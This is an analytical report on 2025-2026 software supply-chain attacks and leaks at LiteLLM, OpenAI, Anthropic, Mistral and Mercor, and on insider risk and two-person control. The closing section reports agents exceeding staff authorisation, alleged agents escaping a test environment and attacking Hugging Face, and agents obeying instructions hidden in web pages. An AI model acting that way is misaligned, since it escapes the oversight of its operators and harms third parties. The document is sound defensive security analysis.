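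As another safeguard, LiteLLM normally has one engineer start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that it could publish more often for a while, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release between them. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

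The relaxed rule made the attack easier, but the attack would probably have succeeded without it. Jensen and Wang point out that anyone with an owner's token could have relaxed the rule. They think the attacker used two engineers' identities instead because switching off the rule would have left more conspicuous log entries.

From then on, events moved quickly. The times below come from The Hacker News and from Jensen and Wang.

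| October 21 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39–11:40 | LiteLLM's pipeline publishes the malicious version on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The malicious Docker images follow |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

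An outsider reported the attack within half an hour, but LiteLLM took most of another hour to find out. It was before six in the morning in California. The Docker images stayed up longer than the PyPI version because the company had to wake the people with access to them. Using the official image had protected customers in March, but this time those who requested its floating "latest" version were exposed.

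LiteLLM then blocked its registries from publishing anything new and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it knew to be safe. It also began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier. This thorough response included the step missing in May.

Early accounts of the attack were partly wrong. According to the Korean forum post, written on the day of the root-cause analysis but before it came out, LiteLLM believed the GitHub token had come from the logs of a different internal system. Jensen and Wang, who work for the company, corrected this themselves. They have an interest in how the company looks, but their account is easier to believe because they admit to an unrevoked key and an unrestricted owner's token.

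### What happened to the people who installed it

The malicious version was on PyPI for just under two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Martin writes that the attack is "believed to have hit tens of thousands of users", but as in March, the number of downloads isn't the number of victims. An automated system that rebuilt a program every ten minutes during that period would have added ten downloads to the total.

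Some people clearly did lose credentials. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models those accounts could use. Wiz recognised this as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on somebody else's account and leave the owner with the bill. A company that found the malware that day but waited until the next morning to change its keys would have been too late.

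When Martin wrote on October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in linked to the release. This is only weak evidence that little happened, because the attack was just five days old and companies tend to announce break-ins only when they have to. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the release on an internet-connected machine to assume the attackers had their credentials, and to change every password and key the machine could reach.

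The October attacker is unknown. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack.

The October attacker had an ordinary motive. Free use of AI models is worth money, and the criminals went for it first, both inside LiteLLM and among its users. For an AI developer, that would mean a stolen key to a model, which is much less serious than a stolen copy of the weights. But the malware collected whatever secrets it found, and an attacker who got keys from inside an AI developer might have realized they were worth more than free use of a model.

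### TanStack and valid proof of origin

A sensible lesson from the March attack would have been to check that a package comes from its project's own pipeline. A registry can support this check with *provenance*, a signed statement of which repository and which automated process produced a package. A file that an attacker uploads directly with a stolen token, as in March, has no such statement or the wrong one, so a user who requires provenance can refuse it.

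The TanStack compromise of May 2026 got past this defence. The attackers got their own code into what the project's release process built, so the malicious packages carried valid proof of origin, which correctly showed that they came from that process. Malware from these packages reached the devices of two OpenAI employees, among others.

Provenance is like a postmark, which is hard to forge and shows which post office handled a parcel but not who packed it. Provenance is still worth having because it forces attackers to break into the release process, which is usually more work than stealing a publishing token.

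The same thing happened at LiteLLM five months later. The company had strengthened its release process after March, but LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious October version. Since mid-November it has signed its releases without a stored signing key, so attackers have no such key to steal. An attacker who controls the pipeline could still use it to sign a malicious release.

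On May 11, 2026, according to a LiteLLM notice, the security company Aikido discovered a coordinated attack that had published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was the official Python package of Mistral AI, the French model developer. Software published by an AI developer can therefore carry malware, although LiteLLM's notice doesn't describe how the attackers got into Mistral's package.

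### Whether thin maintenance made the difference

A fair test of whether thin maintenance made an attack possible is to imagine the same attack on a project with five maintainers who read all of one another's changes. If it would still have succeeded, thin maintenance wasn't the cause.

The March attack on LiteLLM would very likely have succeeded even if the project had had more maintainers. The poisoned scanner came from a company that sells security products, and it would have stolen secrets from any pipeline that ran it without pinning the version and had access to a publishing token. Trend Micro concluded that the campaign crossed five software platforms and didn't specifically target AI infrastructure. LiteLLM was one of many projects exposed to it. Five careful maintainers might have pinned the scanner by its hash, but many well-staffed teams don't.

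The TanStack case supports the same conclusion. TanStack is a well-known project with several people behind it, and its users could not have protected themselves by checking where the packages came from. This would apply only in part to XZ Utils and Axios, because the attackers there manipulated a particular maintainer.

The October incident is the closest public case to the worry about small internal tools. Staff had built the experimental platform for their own use, and it held a token with far more permissions than it needed. The attacker used a leaked key and did not need to find a flaw in the platform's code. With a narrower token, the key would have given the attacker access to an agent platform and perhaps led to some odd proposals on GitHub, and LiteLLM's users would probably never have heard about it.

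Still, it isn't a clear example of thin maintenance, because Jensen and Wang don't mention how many people looked after the platform. More than one person may well have known about the leak in May, since the company found it quickly and drew up a list of keys to revoke. But the company didn't finish the list. The same can happen with a tool that has five maintainers if each assumes that another has done the work, though it is more likely with a single owner who has moved on to another project. GitGuardian found that most of the secrets it confirmed in 2022 still worked four years later, which suggests that this kind of failure is common in companies of every sort.

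The more general problem is that the public record consists almost entirely of popular packages. A poisoned release leaves thousands of copies for researchers to find, and in October an outsider found one within 26 minutes. An attacker who used a leaked key to enter one company's agent runner, and stayed within that company, would leave no copies for outsiders to examine. The public learned about LiteLLM's platform because the attacker went on to publish malware through it. The record therefore shows that attacks of this kind can start in internal tools, but not how often they do.

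Quickly written in-house code can also help by replacing outside packages that might be attacked. LiteLLM was unaffected by the May attack on Mistral's package because it had never installed the package. It contacts Mistral's service directly over the web, with the same general-purpose component it uses for every other provider. A coding agent can now write a small connection like that in minutes.

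## What has happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and their suppliers

The fifth premise is that small internal tools have, or can get, access worth stealing. Incidents at AI developers support it only indirectly. Several became public between November 2025 and October 2026, and no public account traces any of them to a small staff-built tool. But some show how much an attacker can get from one employee's login or one pipeline's secrets, and staff-built tools often use the same logins and secrets.

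### Two poisoned packages at OpenAI

The pipeline that ran the malicious version of Axios on March 31, 2026 signs the Mac versions of ChatGPT Desktop, the Codex app, the Codex command-line tool, and the Atlas web browser. It also held the material OpenAI uses for notarization, a check in which Apple scans an app and approves it. With the signing and notarization material, an attacker could have distributed a fake ChatGPT that Macs would open without a warning.

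OpenAI judged the certificate "likely not successfully exfiltrated", but if only the order and timing of the steps protected it, the company was lucky. A minimum release age, one of the two missing safeguards, would have blocked the malicious versions even if set to one day, because they were available for only about three hours.

OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen anyway. It stopped notarizing apps signed with it, reviewed past notarizations for anything unexpected, and checked that nobody had altered its published software. But it waited until May 8 to cancel the certificate, because cancelling it at once could have stopped Macs from opening newly downloaded copies of its genuine apps. Until then, a Mac would have blocked a new fake app signed with the certificate by default, though the user could have overridden the block.

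The TanStack attack came on May 11, three days after that deadline. OpenAI had responded to the Axios incident by setting a minimum release age for packages its staff install and adding software that checks where new packages come from. It was introducing these protections in phases, and two employees' devices did not yet have them. OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download. The minimum release age probably matters more here than the origin check, because the malicious TanStack packages carried valid proof of origin.

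A phased rollout protects a company less than the share of finished devices suggests. Suppose a company has 5,000 devices, and each unprotected one has a 0.5% chance of installing a particular poisoned package before somebody removes it. When 90% of the devices have the protection, 500 don't, and the chance that at least one of them installs the package is

$$1-0.995^{500}\approx 0.92$$

With 99% protected, it is still 22%.

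The malware used the two employees' access to search some of OpenAI's internal code repositories. These held the signing certificates for the company's iOS, Mac and Windows apps and, according to OpenAI's answers to customers' questions, Android apps. OpenAI confirmed only that "limited credential material" was stolen and doesn't specify whether that included the certificates. It replaced the certificates as a precaution, so Mac users had to update again by June 12, five weeks after the previous deadline. It also isolated the affected devices, replaced every credential in the affected repositories, and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials.

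OpenAI blames the unfinished rollout, but where it kept the certificates was arguably a second gap. If they had been in a secure store that only the signing pipeline could access, malware on two employees' devices probably would not have reached them. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the certificates being encrypted or the two employees working on releases. Either way, the case is good evidence for the fifth premise, because a dashboard running with either employee's token could have opened the same repositories.

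### From a user forum to the source code

In the summer of 2026, three researchers at the security startup Hacktron combined two weaknesses to get from OpenAI's public user forum into its internal code (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*). The first was in Discourse, the open-source discussion platform the forum runs on, which relied on an image-processing tool with a serious flaw. The tool's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse hadn't adopted the fix. The second was a configuration mistake in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets employees use one login for many services, including the forum and sensitive internal systems.

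The researchers, who had developed the attack with Claude, took over an employee's account to see how far the problem went. The account gave them access to OpenAI's internal GitHub environment, where, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the company keeps its "algorithmic secrets", presumably its methods for training and running models. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of hearing about it.

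Deutscher says the report to OpenAI was made on June 24. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes Hacktron's description, which dates the attack to July 25 and mentions several employees' accounts. Hacktron is more likely to be right about its own work.

If those sources are right about the repository, this is the most serious of the OpenAI cases. It began in a user forum, which holds little worth stealing and which few people would think of protecting. The sign-on system made the forum dangerous, just as the engineer's choice of token largely determines how dangerous her dashboard is. OpenAI seems to have had nothing between the forum and the code like the separate service that Dylan Vassallo's team there built to shield the performance management system.

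The forum was also running old code with a known flaw, which is what people fear from abandoned in-house tools. Discourse is widely used and has paid maintainers, but that didn't guarantee a prompt fix.

### Claude Code's source

Anthropic caused its best-known leak itself. On March 31, 2026, the day of the Axios attack, it published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm and included a source map by mistake, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*. Companies often compress a program before publishing it, which makes the code hard to read, and a source map lets programmers trace the compressed code back to the original when they look for bugs. This one pointed to the complete original source code in Anthropic's cloud storage, where anyone could download it.

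The original code was about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, posted about it on X, and within hours people had copied the code to many places, so withdrawing the release couldn't undo the leak.

Anthropic described the incident as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that it had exposed no customer data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic accidentally exposes Claude Code source code in npm packaging error* (2026). That description is fair in the sense that nobody broke in. But people will always make packaging mistakes, and the release process lacked an automatic safeguard against them. It could have allowed only listed files into the package, or shown somebody the package's contents before publishing it. Both measures are simple and have been standard for years.

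People disagreed about how much harm the leak did. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the compressed program had always been public and already contained the important prompts. The leaked version added the original names and comments, as well as features that Anthropic hadn't announced. It would also help anyone trying to get round Claude Code's defences against hidden instructions, because it showed where those defences were. The leak did not include the model itself.

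Anthropic's Claude Code also depends on Axios, so customers who installed or updated it through npm during the attack that morning may have received the malicious version. The warning includes no reports of infections by this route.

Several outlets reported that Anthropic had made the same mistake before. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026), citing the cryptocurrency and blockchain outlet Odaily, says this happened in February 2025 and that Anthropic withdrew the old version and deleted the source map. InfoQ says Anthropic reportedly shipped source maps in 2025 too, and in one place counts the March leak as the third. Neither outlet quotes Anthropic about the earlier leaks. The report is plausible because outsiders can easily inspect old npm packages, but the number of earlier leaks is uncertain. If it is true, Anthropic removed the file in 2025 without adding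 a check that would catch the next one. LiteLLM similarly overwrote its leaked master key but left the key working.

Less than a week before the Claude Code leak, people found documents about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic hadn't yet announced, in a publicly accessible data cache. In both incidents, the company put confidential material where the public could read it.

### Cathedral and the software that every company buys

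In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through outside suppliers' software for administration, sales, HR and IT. Cathedral says the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

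Anthropic agrees that Cathedral got into a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It says Cathedral never reached customer conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights, and that its own monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access the same day. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral replies that it looked at as little data as possible.

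*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to the business software only after giving up. This is consistent with Cathedral's figure of 12 hours if Cathedral counted from the moment it changed targets. Both companies have a commercial interest in how the break-in is described. Investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion, and a quick break-in at a famous company is good advertising for it, while Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful about safety.

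Neither side has named the suppliers or the flaws, so it isn't known which safeguard was missing. The flaws may have been in the suppliers' code, which Anthropic couldn't have repaired, or in Anthropic's own setup of the software, which it could have.

If Anthropic's account is right, its own software withstood attack for days, while the software it had bought failed within hours. That is weak evidence against worrying mainly about what staff build, because Cathedral presumably attacked internet-facing systems that a security team looks after. Nobody has said whether Cathedral tried anything like a recruiter's page on an internal network.

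The Slack messages are the most worrying item on Cathedral's list because an attacker may find working keys in them. GitGuardian found that secrets often leak in services such as Slack. Neither side has mentioned any keys in these messages.

### Mistral, Mercor and what the thieves claim

Mistral's security advisory (Mistral, 2026) partly explains how malicious code got into the company's official package, which the LiteLLM notice about the May campaign didn't explain. TanStack's poisoned packages spread a worm, malware that copies itself from one victim to the next, and it reached a Mistral developer's device. Malicious versions of Mistral's packages then appeared on npm and PyPI, presumably because the device held credentials for publishing there.

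The packages stayed up for roughly three hours on each registry. Those on npm didn't work because they tried to run a file that wasn't there. The one on PyPI worked on Linux machines and collected credentials from anyone whose program loaded it. Mistral closed its investigation on May 14, two days after publishing the advisory, and concluded that there was "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure", but didn't name a missing safeguard. Requiring a second person to approve each release might have stopped the worm from publishing anything.

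According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the criminal group TeamPCP offered to sell 450 of Mistral's code repositories for about $25,000, describing them as roughly five gigabytes of internal code for training, testing and delivering models. Mistral confirmed that packages had been contaminated but said its core systems and users' data were unaffected.

Both accounts could be true, because attackers could copy many repositories from a developer's device without touching the company's servers. In that case, "no impact on infrastructure" would be accurate and would leave out the main loss. But TeamPCP needed buyers, so it had reason to exaggerate. The price is also very low for the training code of one of Europe's leading AI developers, which suggests that the files were less valuable than advertised or that few people wanted to risk being caught buying them.

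Mercor, a startup that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, had a similar dispute after the March attack on LiteLLM. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies hit through LiteLLM, and the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have its data. Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that the group claimed hundreds of gigabytes. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, puts the claim at about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Mercor didn't immediately answer Smalley's questions about the claim.

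The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that a class action covers more than 40,000 people. Fortune treats the claim that the thieves got information about how these companies train their models as unconfirmed. Mercor's case also shows a limit of securing internal tools, since an AI developer could review every dashboard its staff made and still lose some of its training secrets through a data supplier that installed a bad version of LiteLLM.

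### Two more ways in through suppliers

A supplier can also leak data through its own systems. In November 2025, an attacker got into Mixpanel, which measured how people used the website for OpenAI's developer platform, and exported customer data. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations and account numbers as possibly affected. It rules out chats, passwords, API keys and payment details. Mixpanel discovered the attacker on November 9 but didn't send OpenAI the affected data until November 25. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing the security of its other suppliers.

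In the other case, people outside the approved group got access to Mythos itself in April 2026, weeks after the documents about it had leaked. Anthropic was releasing the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a commentator who said that getting in took only a contractor, the pattern of a web address and a lucky guess on the first day. Fortune (2026) quotes another commentator, Lindner, who reasons that if a group on the chat service Discord got in, China must already have done so.

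Lindner's conclusion is a guess, and using Mythos through Anthropic's service gives someone much less than having its weights would, since Anthropic can cut off anyone it notices. But the case shows that a guessable web address and a contractor's access can be very useful to someone trying to break into an AI developer's systems, and the engineer's dashboard also has a web address that someone might guess.

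### Sorting the cases

Many of the cases belong in more than one column, because a poisoned package does harm only where a company's settings let it in.

| Case | Quickly built or thinly owned tool | Configuration or process gap | Outside software or supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's signing pipeline, March 2026 | no | movable version label, no release age | Axios library |
| OpenAI staff devices, May 2026 | none reported | protections not yet installed | TanStack libraries |
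| OpenAI's user forum, summer 2026 | no | single sign-on | Discourse |
| OpenAI customer data, November 2025 | no | none reported | Mixpanel |
| Claude Code source, March 2026 | no | no check of package contents | none |
| Mythos documents, March 2026 | unknown | public data cache | unknown |
| Access to Mythos, April 2026 | unknown | guessable address | contractor |
| Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 | none reported | unknown | sales, HR and IT software |
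| Mistral's packages, May 2026 | none reported | unknown | TanStack libraries |
| Mercor, March 2026 | unknown | unknown | LiteLLM |

Outside software or a supplier played a part in eight of the ten incidents, and six involved a gap in the developer's own settings or procedures. None is confirmed to have involved a small tool. Only the Claude Code incident centred on a tool known to be largely AI-written, but Claude Code has a full team and the fault was not in the AI-written code.

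The October attack on LiteLLM, a supplier to companies that use AI models, arguably belongs in that column too, because it began in a staff-built agent platform that held an unrestricted token. An AI developer's agent runner could well hold a similar token.

The cases of Axios and Mistral's packages suggest that thin ownership may also sit outside the company. At Axios, one maintainer's account was enough to publish a release. An important OpenAI pipeline ran the malicious version, and was therefore exposed to the weakness of a project that OpenAI didn't run. Counting only the tools that staff build would miss this risk.

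The fifth premise seems sound for tools built in a hurry with the owner's own login, but it is unproven for other tools. The two staff devices led to signing certificates, the employee's forum account led to the main code, and the developer's device at Mistral led to published packages. A staff-built tool that runs with its owner's token has roughly the same access. A tool with its own narrow, read-only token has much less, and no public case involves one.

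### Taking the companies' word for it

In nearly every case, the only source for what the attackers didn't reach is the company that had the incident. The denials vary in strength. Anthropic said flatly that Cathedral hadn't reached source code or weights. OpenAI said it "found no evidence" that anyone had compromised its intellectual property in March or May. That statement reports the result of an investigation, so its value depends on how complete the company's records were. Attackers can delete records, as the October attacker did with some of LiteLLM's.

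OpenAI's notices don't name the outside forensics firm it hired or include the firm's findings. Honest first statements can also be incomplete. OpenAI first wrote that the Mixpanel incident affected users of its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. A little over three weeks later, it added that a limited number of ChatGPT users were affected and said it had already notified them along with everyone else.

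Cathedral's account gives rare outside support to Anthropic's denial that Claude's weights were reached. Cathedral wanted attention, and a claim to have reached the weights would have drawn far more of it than salary data, yet it described access only to business systems. This isn't proof, because Cathedral says it deliberately kept its access small and may have stopped before finding out what else it could reach.

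The published cases are also a selected sample. OpenAI had to explain the Axios and TanStack attacks because it needed Mac users to update their apps, and Mistral had to warn people who had installed its packages. Hacktron and Cathedral publicised their own break-ins, and Shou found the Claude Code source on a public registry. In Mercor's case, a criminal group was advertising the stolen data. If a thief used a staff dashboard's token to copy training logs and then kept quiet, the theft would not become public in any of these ways.

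In 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees talked about their work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* reports that the company told its board and staff but not the public, because the intruder hadn't taken information about customers or partners. Executives didn't tell law enforcement either, since they didn't think a foreign government was involved. The New York Times revealed the break-in the next year. A company that followed OpenAI's reasoning could keep quiet about nearly any theft from an internal tool.

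Victims of the LiteLLM campaign were also slow to come forward. SANS counted Mercor as the first organisation to acknowledge officially that it had been hit. Mercor did so a week after the malicious versions appeared, and said that thousands of companies were affected. A week is a short time, though, and more victims may have come forward since.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this selection could hide. Suppose half of all break-ins at AI developers and their suppliers come through small internal tools, and half through other routes. Suppose also that 50% of the break-ins through other routes become public but only 5% of those through small tools. Small tools would then account for one in eleven of the published cases. Leaving out the two leaks in which nobody broke in, the table has eight cases, and the chance that none of the eight would involve a small tool is

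$$\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^{8}\approx 0.47$$

On those assumptions, the public record would look like this nearly half the time even if small tools were the most common way in, and nearly all the time if attackers hardly ever used them. The cases can't show which is true, so an AI developer that wants to know would have to look at its own unpublished incidents.

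## Insider risk

*Insider risk* is harm done through legitimate access, whether by staff who steal or make mistakes or by outsiders using an employee's account. Most attackers in the published cases began outside the company, but several ended up using such an account, where their activity would have looked to a security team like an employee's normal work.

CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, defines an insider as anyone who has, or used to have, authorised access to an organisation's important assets. A *malicious insider* uses that access to do harm on purpose, and a *careless insider* does harm by mistake. An attacker who takes over an honest employee's account poses a similar risk, because the attacker can do whatever the account allows.

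### The same dashboard in different hands

Suppose the engineer's dashboard of stalled training runs uses her own token, which can read every project's logs and start and stop runs. She has added a button that restarts a stalled run. Most of the dozen colleagues who use the dashboard are normally allowed to open only their own projects' logs.

Suppose an engineer builds a dashboard that connects to the scheduling system with her own token, and her colleagues use it too. One colleague has secretly accepted a job at a competitor, and for a month he reads a few logs from other projects each evening. The scheduling system records only the engineer's token, so an investigator would suspect her first. Another colleague is tired and restarts the wrong run, which wastes two days of computing. Later, somebody steals a contractor's login and finds the dashboard in the contractor's bookmarks, which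 gives the thief more access than the contractor was granted.

Security researchers call a program like this dashboard a *confused deputy*, because it uses its own authority on behalf of people who have less. The dashboard gives its author almost no new access, but everyone else who uses it gains any access that she has and they lack. A tool that a senior engineer builds is therefore riskier when contractors use it than when her peers do, even if the code has no flaws.

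The engineer is a careless insider by CERT's definition, since she unintentionally lent out her access. "Careless" is a bit unfair, because most sensible people would do the same at a company that praises staff for building tools and has no quick way to issue a read-only token.

### Separation of duties and two-person control

*Separation of duties* divides a task so that nobody can do all of it alone. For example, the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details can't also approve payments to that supplier. *Two-person control* is stricter and requires two authorised people to take part in the same act, as when two officers must each turn a key. Under the NIST glossary's definition, each person must also be able to recognise when the procedure is going wrong, so a colleague who approves code he can't read doesn't meet the requirement.

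A tool with one author, one operator and no log can defeat both two-person approval and later audits. Suppose an AI developer requires one engineer to request a large training run and another to approve it. An engineer who is tired of waiting writes a script that does both steps, using an access token that happens to permit both. The rule is still in place, but he now makes the decision alone. Nobody else runs the script, so nobody would notice if he changed what it approves. Because it keeps no log, an auditor couldn't work out afterwards which runs a second person had reviewed.

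Two-person control also depends on the two people failing independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance in a year that any given engineer would approve a harmful release, through malice, carelessness or a stolen login. Call that $p$. If two engineers must approve and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is $p^2$, or one in 10,000. But a single event might compromise both at once, such as malware on a server that stores both their tokens. If that has probability $c$, the overall chance is

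$$c+(1-c)\,p^2$$

If $c$ is one in a thousand, the result is about 0.11%, eleven times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event. Roughly this happened at LiteLLM in October, when one intrusion gave the attacker the tokens of both engineers needed to publish a release. A small tool that stores several colleagues' tokens raises $c$ for every rule that relies on those colleagues checking each other.

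### How often insiders are involved

The telecoms company Verizon publishes the best-known count of breaches each year. In the newest edition, which uses data from 2025, more breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw (31%) than with stolen credentials for the first time (Verizon, 2026). The security company Mimecast highlights Verizon's finding that 62% of more than 22,000 breaches involved a "human element".

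That 62% includes outsiders who trick staff or log in with stolen passwords, so it is not the share caused by insiders. DomainTools reproduces the breakdown from the 2025 edition, in which credential abuse played a part in 32% of breaches, deception in 23%, errors in 14%, and staff interacting with malware in 7%. The categories overlap, and only errors come mainly from careless insiders.

Verizon's 2024 Data Breach Investigations Report attributed 35% of breaches to insiders, up from about 20% a year earlier. Errors such as sending data to the wrong person made up 73% of these insider breaches, or about 26% of all breaches. Everything else insiders did, including theft, accounted for about 9% of all breaches.

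The exact shares are unreliable because they depend on who sends Verizon data. In 2024 the contributors included several new bodies that receive compulsory breach reports, which tend to include many misdirected letters and e-mails. Errors of all kinds fell from 28% of breaches in that edition to 14% in the next, too large a drop for greater care to explain. The figures still support the claim that insiders make mistakes more often than they steal. But they cover hospitals, shops and town halls as well as technology companies, and a thief has more to gain at an AI developer than at most of these.

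CERT has studied the deliberate cases more closely. The 2022 edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* recommends 22 practices, including separation of duties, and draws on a collection of more than 3,000 incidents. Many of those come from court records and news reports, so the collection leans towards insiders who were caught and prosecuted, which rarely happens to an engineer who leaves a token in a dashboard. The guide is mainly advice and doesn't show how much each practice reduces theft.

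*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, collects mistakes that organisations made before an insider harmed them. Bunn and Sagan wrote it mainly for people who guard nuclear material, and one of their cases is the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her bodyguards. They warn against assuming that insider threats only happen elsewhere, that background checks will prevent them, that colleagues will act on warning signs, or that staff follow the security rules. The last warning applies most directly to small tools, since the engineer with the approval script broke a security rule to save time and meant no harm.

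Bunn and Sagan's guide is useful for deciding what to check, but not for estimating risk. They chose organisations where something went badly wrong, so they can't say how many others made the same mistakes without the same result.

### The engineers at Google and OpenAI

Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. A later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) describes the files as covering the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train large models. In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train such models.

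In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 he was sentenced to a year less one day in prison, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing.

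None of these accounts mentions an internal tool. Ding had an employee's access and somewhere to put the files. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet the uploads went on for a year, and Google detected the copying too late to get the material back. The case is strong evidence that a single insider can take valuable AI secrets, but it doesn't show whether dashboards add to that risk. A complete inventory of Google's staff-built tools probably wouldn't have stopped Ding.

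An internal tool appears in the case of an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested on October 9, 2026. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco, where staff found it on September 30. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial is scheduled for January 20, 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors haven't charged him with espionage. In late November a judge ruled that he could leave jail on a $1 million bond, according to *Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI executive conference room to be freed* (Compton, 2026).

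Prosecutors say the arrested employee's computer held dozens of recordings made at OpenAI that September, many of them touching on possible trade secrets. The defence says prosecutors have admitted they found no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. OpenAI said in October that it had no indications that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

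The tool was a "productivity agent" that OpenAI staff use. Gioino (2026) writes in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that, according to allegations in court papers, the engineer asked the agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met, weeks before the device appeared. If that is true, the agent saved him some time, but a receptionist could have told him much the same. There is no sign that the agent was quickly built or thinly maintained, and nobody has suggested that it malfunctioned.

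The agent kept a record of the questions, which prosecutors now quote. If he had looked up the rooms on a colleague's home-made page that kept no log, investigators would have had less evidence. Gioino asked OpenAI whether the questions had alerted anyone before staff found the device, but the company hadn't replied when she published.

A lawsuit by Apple is closer to the problem of the forgotten token. Apple alleges that a "rare" bug let a former employee who had joined OpenAI keep access to confidential information on its servers for weeks after he left, according to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026). CERT's definition of insiders includes former staff for this reason. If Apple is right, even a large company with a proper process for removing leavers can miss one, and that process may not cover a token that someone pasted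 into a script. But the alleged bug was in Apple's own systems, and nothing in the excerpted complaint suggests that a staff-built tool was responsible.

### An AI agent with an employee's login

An engineer runs a coding agent with her login for three hours. It can open every repository she can, and the company's logs record its actions as hers.

CERT defined an insider with people in mind, and there is a reasonable case for limiting the term to people. Much of the research on insiders is about debts, grievances and resignations, which don't apply to an AI agent. Background checks and the threat of prison don't work on an agent either. On this view, the agent is a tool, and the engineer is the insider responsible for it.

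That works well enough while the agent does what she asked, but when it does something she didn't ask for and would have refused, blaming her does little to prevent a repeat. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had exceeded what its staff had authorised. Separately, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI missed signs of agents leaving a test environment in July, and learned of their attack on the AI platform Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

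An agent can also go wrong in ways that resemble each kind of human insider. An agent that misreads a vague request and deletes the wrong folder is like a careless colleague. One that follows instructions hidden in a web page is much like a hijacked account. One whose training has given it aims that conflict with the company's is close to a malicious insider, though researchers disagree about how likely this is.

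In some respects agents are easier to manage than people. A company can test an agent thousands of times before giving it any access, read everything it did, and switch it off immediately. But a company may run hundreds of copies at once, and text that misleads one will probably mislead many of the others. This makes $c$ large in the formula for two-person control, so one copy's approval of another's change adds less protection than a second person's would.

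It makes sense to treat an AI agent as an insider when deciding what it may access and whose name its actions are logged under, while keeping people responsible for the consequences. Most of the difficulty comes from an agent using an engineer's login. If the agent has its own account, an investigator can at least tell its actions from the engineer's.

### What heavy monitoring costs

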